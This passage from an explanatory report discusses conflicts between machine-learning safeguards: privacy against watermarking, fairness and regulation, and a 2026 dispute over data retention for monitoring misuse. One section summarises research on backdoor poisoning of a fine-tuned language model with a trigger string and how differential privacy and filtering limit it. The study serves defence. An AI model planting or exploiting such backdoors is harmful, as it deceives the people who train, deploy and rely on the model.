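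*Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Szyller and Asokan, 2022) measured a conflict between DP and watermarking. To watermark a model, its owner trains it to give chosen answers to 100 odd images. If a suspected copy gives the same answers, the owner has evidence of theft. The watermark is in effect a backdoor, so DP suppresses it as it would an attacker's backdoor. With DP at ε = 3, the models' accuracy on the watermark images fell from 97–99% to 12–36%.

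Loosening the settings of either defence did not produce an acceptable compromise. Szyller and Asokan got better results by training on the watermark images without DP and on everything else with it. This restored watermark accuracy to 97% on handwritten digits and 99% on pictures of clothes, but only to 67% on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the private model classified just 39% of ordinary photographs correctly. They also ask whether the redesigned models still count as private, since some updates had no protection. The answer may depend on whether the watermark images contain anything that needs protecting.

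Another option was to replace the watermark with dataset inference, which looks for signs that a suspected copy learned from the owner's data. This method kept working alongside DP, but it could also lead the lab to accuse an innocent developer who had trained a model on similar data.

Testing every pair of defences this way takes a lot of resources. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) proposes a quick screening method. It checks whether the later defence blocks something the earlier one relies on, as DP blocks the memorisation behind a watermark, and whether it undoes changes the earlier one made. On 30 combinations that nobody had studied, the method reached 86% balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on combinations that work and combinations that don't. The simpler rule that two defences work together if they act at different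 stages of development scored 36%. The method is accurate enough for deciding which pairs to test first, but it doesn't measure how large a conflict is.

### Why one measurement can mislead

The size of an interaction can change completely with the conditions of the test. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, fine-tuned a language model with three billion parameters to label 67,349 short texts as positive or negative. Some of the training texts contained the meaningless string "cf" and a label chosen by the attacker. The table shows how often the string later triggered that label:

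| Poisoned texts | No DP | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

A lab that tested differential privacy with 67 poisoned texts alone would conclude that it stops backdoors, while a lab that used 3,367 alone would conclude that it has no effect. This fits the group-privacy formula, in which protection weakens as the number of poisoned records grows.

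The results also show why a lab should keep its reasons for each safeguard separate. Against 67 poisoned texts, ε = 8 gave almost as much protection as ε = 1 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points instead of 5.7, so only a need for stronger privacy could justify ε = 1. If the lab's main worry is poisoning, a separate filter may work better. ONION, which deletes words that seem out of place, kept the backdoor's success rate to about 8% or less at every level of poisoning and lowered accuracy by roughly 2 points, though it would probably do worse against a trigger made of ordinary words.

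### What happens when separate regulators set the limits

All this assumes that one decision-maker wants the best overall balance. In practice, the people who build a model and the people who set limits on it often want different things. Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, simulated this with three players. A builder wants the most accurate model, a privacy regulator sets a maximum ε, and a fairness regulator sets a maximum difference γ between groups. The regulators can fine the builder in proportion to any excess, so the builder tries to minimise

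$$\text{error} + \lambda_{\text{fair}}C_{\text{fair}}\max(0,\hat\gamma-\gamma) + \lambda_{\text{priv}}C_{\text{priv}}\max(0,\hat\varepsilon-\varepsilon)$$

Here γ̂ and ε̂ are the model's actual values, the regulators set the size of the fines through the two C's, and each λ converts a fine into the amount of error the builder would accept to avoid it.

For one set of face photographs, Yaghini and colleagues estimated λ_priv at 0.01. Suppose exceeding the privacy limit by 4 would reduce a builder's error by 5 percentage points. If C_priv is 1, the fine is equivalent to 0.01 × 1 × 4 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points of error, so the builder breaks the limit and pays the fine. If C_priv is 1.5, the fine is equivalent to 6 points, so the builder complies.

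The simulation begins with a Pareto frontier calculated by training many models with different limits, which all three players can see. The players take turns moving along the frontier in whatever direction reduces their own losses. After each round, the program trains a new model to check that the chosen point is achievable.

When the regulators announced limits but no fines, the builder ended up breaking either the privacy limit or the fairness limit in all four tests. In a test on handwritten digits, the model became fairer but less private than the regulators required. Fairness in that test meant that differential privacy had a small disparate impact, which a builder can reduce by weakening the privacy protection.

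The order of moves also mattered, because whoever moves first starts the bargaining from their own preferred point. When the builder moved first, its models, which could decline to answer, were about 5 points more accurate and answered 5 points more of the queries. The difference between groups rose by only 0.02, but ε was 4 higher on average.

In another test, the regulators began with fines that were too low, and many runs broke the fairness limit. Tripling both fines fixed that, but privacy violations grew until the privacy regulator raised its fine again. A builder pressed to meet one limit may recover the lost accuracy by doing worse on another, so regulators who work separately can undermine each other.

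No company or regulator took part in these simulations. The builder responds to fines exactly as the formula predicts, and the regulators can measure ε, which Yaghini and colleagues admit is very hard to do without access to the training process. They also found that the frontier differs from task to task, so the figure of 4 doesn't transfer to other models. The more useful result for a lab is that the builder didn't keep to limits when exceeding them had no consequences. A lab's privacy and fairness teams should set their limits before the product team trains anything, and should be able to stop a release that exceeds them.

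### Four rules for choosing

Once a lab can't improve one safeguard without weakening another, it could treat privacy as a fixed constraint, set a minimum standard for the worst-off group, try to minimise total harm, or apply the test that courts use when rights conflict.

The best argument for a fixed privacy limit is that a lab can retrain an inaccurate model but can't make a leaked diagnosis private again. Patients may also have shared their scans because they were promised privacy, and that promise means little if the lab can loosen the limit whenever accuracy suffers. The strongest objection is that the limit's exact value is partly arbitrary. No principle justifies a sharp line between ε = 1 and ε = 2, yet a limit of 1 leaves group B with a model that is wrong 30% of the time.

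A **minimum accuracy for the worst-off group** protects the people who stand to lose most, and a lab can base it on what doctors need. It is also harder to meet with a bad model than a limit on the gap between groups is. A model that is right 70% of the time for both groups has no gap, but both would be better off with 90% and 84%. The main weakness is that the result depends on the minimum chosen, so a lab that sees the results first can choose the minimum that gives the answer it wants. With a minimum of 80%, the strongest privacy allowed is ε = 8, while a minimum of 85% rules out DP and one of 70% permits ε = 1.

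**The least total harm.** This rule counts everyone and makes the lab state how much it thinks each harm matters. Suppose the model will assess 9,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B in a year, and the lab also estimates how many training patients will have their records exposed in that time:

| Version | Wrong diagnoses | Records exposed |
|---|---|---|
| No DP | 840 | 400 |
| ε = 8 | 1,060 | 60 |
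| ε = 1 | 1,560 | 10 |

If one exposed record is as bad as w wrong diagnoses, the total harm is 840 + 400w without DP, 1,060 + 60w at ε = 8, and 1,560 + 10w at ε = 1. The lab should use no DP if w is below about 0.65, ε = 8 if w is between 0.65 and 10, and ε = 1 if w is above 10. The middle range is wide, so people who disagree widely about w could still agree on ε = 8. But the exposure figures are guesses, and real estimates would not be much better, because a lab cannot know how many attackers will try. The rule can also favor a model that does badly on a small group. A model that scored 94% for group A and 60% for group B would make 940 errors, fewer than the 1,060 at ε = 8.

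European courts use the proportionality test to decide whether a measure may limit a right. The measure must suit a legitimate aim, it must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would work as well, and its harm must not be excessive compared with its benefit. In the *Digital Rights Ireland* case of 2014, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep, for between six months and two years, records of who contacted whom. The court accepted that the records could help to fight serious crime, but found that the directive went beyond what was strictly necessary, partly because it covered people with no link to any crime.

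Under this test, the lab must justify each loss of privacy in the diagnostic model. Moving from ε = 1 to ε = 8 is suitable because group B gains 14 points. It is necessary only if public pretraining or more scans from group B could not achieve the same gain at ε = 1. Removing DP entirely would gain group B just 4 more points and give up the whole privacy guarantee, which a reviewer might well call excessive. The test's main strength is that the lab must look for alternatives before weighing privacy against fairness. But the last step is a judgement without numbers, and the starting point affects the answer. If the lab began with group B's right to equal treatment, it would have to justify adding DP instead.

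The table applies several versions of these rules to the invented case:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| ε of at most 1, then the highest accuracy | ε = 1 |
| At least 80% for both groups, then the strongest privacy | ε = 8 |
| Accuracy gap of at most 5 points | No DP |
| Highest possible accuracy for the worst-off group | No DP |
| ε of at most 1 and at least 80% for both groups | Do not deploy |
| Least total harm | Depends on w |
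| Proportionality | Probably ε = 8 |

Withholding a model can be riskier than deploying it. If doctors working without the model are right about group B 75% of the time, withholding a version that is right 84% of the time harms those patients. If the doctors are right 90% of the time, none of the three versions should replace them. The lab therefore has to measure how accurate decisions are without the model before applying any of these rules.

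For a diagnostic tool, it seems best to start by setting a minimum performance level, based on medical need, before training, and then to use the strongest privacy protection that still lets the model meet it. A fixed privacy limit deserves more weight when a leak could put somebody in danger and a wrong answer would do little harm, as with a keyboard model trained on private messages.

### Who should decide?

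A decision often harms different people from those it benefits. In the invented case, weaker privacy puts the patients in the training data at risk, while most of the benefit goes to later patients. The lab gets a more accurate product to sell, and the hospital that buys it deals with the complaints if the model fails group B. Members of group B who gave their scans may face both the privacy risk and the less accurate results, since people in small groups tend to be easier to identify and models tend to be less accurate for them.

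Szyller and Asokan describe a similar problem among companies. One company may sell training data with a hidden mark that reveals unauthorised use, another may train the model and add its own watermark, and a third may want adversarial training before deploying it. In their experiments, adversarial training destroyed the mark in the data, and the watermark made the model easier to attack on two of three datasets. They suggest that suppliers tell customers in advance which kinds of training are incompatible with their products.

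A lab knows the most about the technical options, so it should measure the trade-offs between safeguards. It is badly placed to make the final choice alone, because accuracy earns it money and other people bear most of the privacy risk. Customers aren't neutral either, since a hospital may care more about its own liability than about the people in another hospital's records. It would be fairer for the law or a regulator to set minimum standards and for a panel to choose among the options that meet them. The panel could include patients whose records were used to train the model, members of the smaller group, and doctors. Consulting the panel on every minor update would be slow and costly, so the lab could reserve it for new uses and for changes that make some group noticeably worse off.

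Third parties are the hardest to include. The future victims of a hacking campaign can't join a panel on log retention because nobody knows who they will be. Organisations that help victims of cybercrime could speak for them, as privacy groups can speak for users.

### What official guidance says

NIST, the US standards agency, warns in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) that dealing with each quality of a trustworthy system separately will not make the system trustworthy, and that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". If so, a lab would do better to set a minimum for each quality than to rely on a combined score, because very strong privacy (a very low ε) could not make up for very poor accuracy in group B.

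In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST warns that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and so affect decisions about fairness. It advises organisations to consider the context and resolve such trade-offs openly and with good reasons, but gives no rule for choosing. NIST is revising the framework, and in July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects. The revision may therefore change the framework's guidance on differences between groups.

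The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives more practical advice in its guidance on AI and data protection. It tells organisations to identify trade-offs when they design or buy a system, and to look for technical ways to reduce them. It says they should also have clear criteria, an independent approval process and a named line of responsibility for the final decision. They should explain the trade-offs to the people affected where appropriate, and review them regularly in light of those people's views and new techniques.

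The ICO's advice assumes that every option under consideration is lawful. An organisation can't use a trade-off to excuse a breach of data protection law, and high accuracy doesn't make up for illegal discrimination. Like NIST, the ICO leaves the choice between lawful options to the organisation, so two labs could follow its advice and reach opposite decisions. The ICO put the guidance under review after the UK changed its data law in June 2025.

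### Did principle or commercial pressure settle the retention dispute?

The 2026 dispute over zero data retention (ZDR) is a public example of a company making such a choice. In the risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic called its 30-day retention rule "essential", despite a commercial risk that it expected would grow if competitors did not follow. Less than two weeks after the report came out, OpenAI offered businesses a way to keep ZDR. On 1 September, Anthropic announced that customers would be able to hold the data themselves.

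Commercial pressure played a part. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* presents the change as a response to customers' concerns, and Anthropic says many customers found it difficult to use models with retention. OpenAI's offer probably did not prompt the change, since Anthropic's consultation with its customers must have taken longer than 13 days, but the offer may have affected the timing.

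The temporary arrangement is the strongest evidence that Anthropic compromised on principle. Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable without any retention until the new system was ready, which suspended a safeguard it had called essential. It might reply that established companies using the model internally are low-risk, and that checks on each request continued. But Anthropic had justified retention partly by the risk that thieves would steal honest companies' credentials, and these customers faced that same risk.

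Principle did shape the final design. The news site The Stack notes that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. A company interested only in sales could have dropped the requirement altogether. Anthropic also left Mythos, its more restricted model, out of the temporary arrangement.

Better engineering may have removed part of the conflict. Under the proportionality test, customer-held logs weaken the argument that Anthropic had to hold the text itself. But an alternative counts against necessity only if it works about as well, and neither company has published the detection rates that would show whether customer-held logs do. Customers may have gained privacy without losing any security, or the two companies may have given up some detection in exchange for privacy. Anthropic could help answer this by publishing how many attacks it caught before, during and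 after the suspension.

The consultation shows that large customers had influence. Anthropic consulted large companies, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Its announcement does not mention privacy groups, the people whose details appear in those companies' prompts, or past victims of AI-assisted attacks. Anthropic gave a new system to large customers, who could threaten to take their business elsewhere, but not to consumers, whose conversations it was already keeping.

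### A procedure for the lab

1. **Set the limits before training.** The lab writes down its aims, the measures it will use, the minimum standard for each group and the largest acceptable ε. It names the person who can stop a release, who should not be responsible for sales or for the model's accuracy.

2. **Measure the whole range.** The lab tests several values of ε, with several training runs at each, and reports each group's error rates as well as its accuracy. It tests attacks at different strengths and measures how well people do without the model. The test groups must be large enough to support the decision. To show with 95% confidence that a true accuracy of 84% is above a floor of 80%, the lab needs about 320 test patients from group B.

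3. **Try to remove the conflict.** The lab tunes the private model, tries public pretraining, looks for more data from the group that loses most, and considers replacing one of the safeguards. It records what each attempt achieved and cost, so that a reviewer can tell whether the remaining conflict is real.

4. **Choose and record the reasons.** The record includes the rejected options, the rule, any weights such as w, the people who will bear the cost and the objections they raised. If the lab changed a limit after seeing the results, it says so and explains why.

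5. **Disclose enough for others to check.** For a private model, this means ε, δ, what counts as one record, and each group's error rates, with noise if the group is small. For monitoring, it means what the provider keeps, for how long, who can read it, and how many confirmed cases the stored data revealed that checks of single requests had missed. Details that would help an attacker can go to an independent auditor instead.

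6. **Set a date and triggers for review.** The lab reopens the decision after an incident, when a new method appears, or when the model's users change. A retention rule should also lapse unless somebody renews it with evidence. If 30 days of logs reveal nothing in a year that seven days would have missed, the provider should shorten the period. If planted attacks lasting three weeks regularly escape a seven-day window, it has a reason to keep the longer one.
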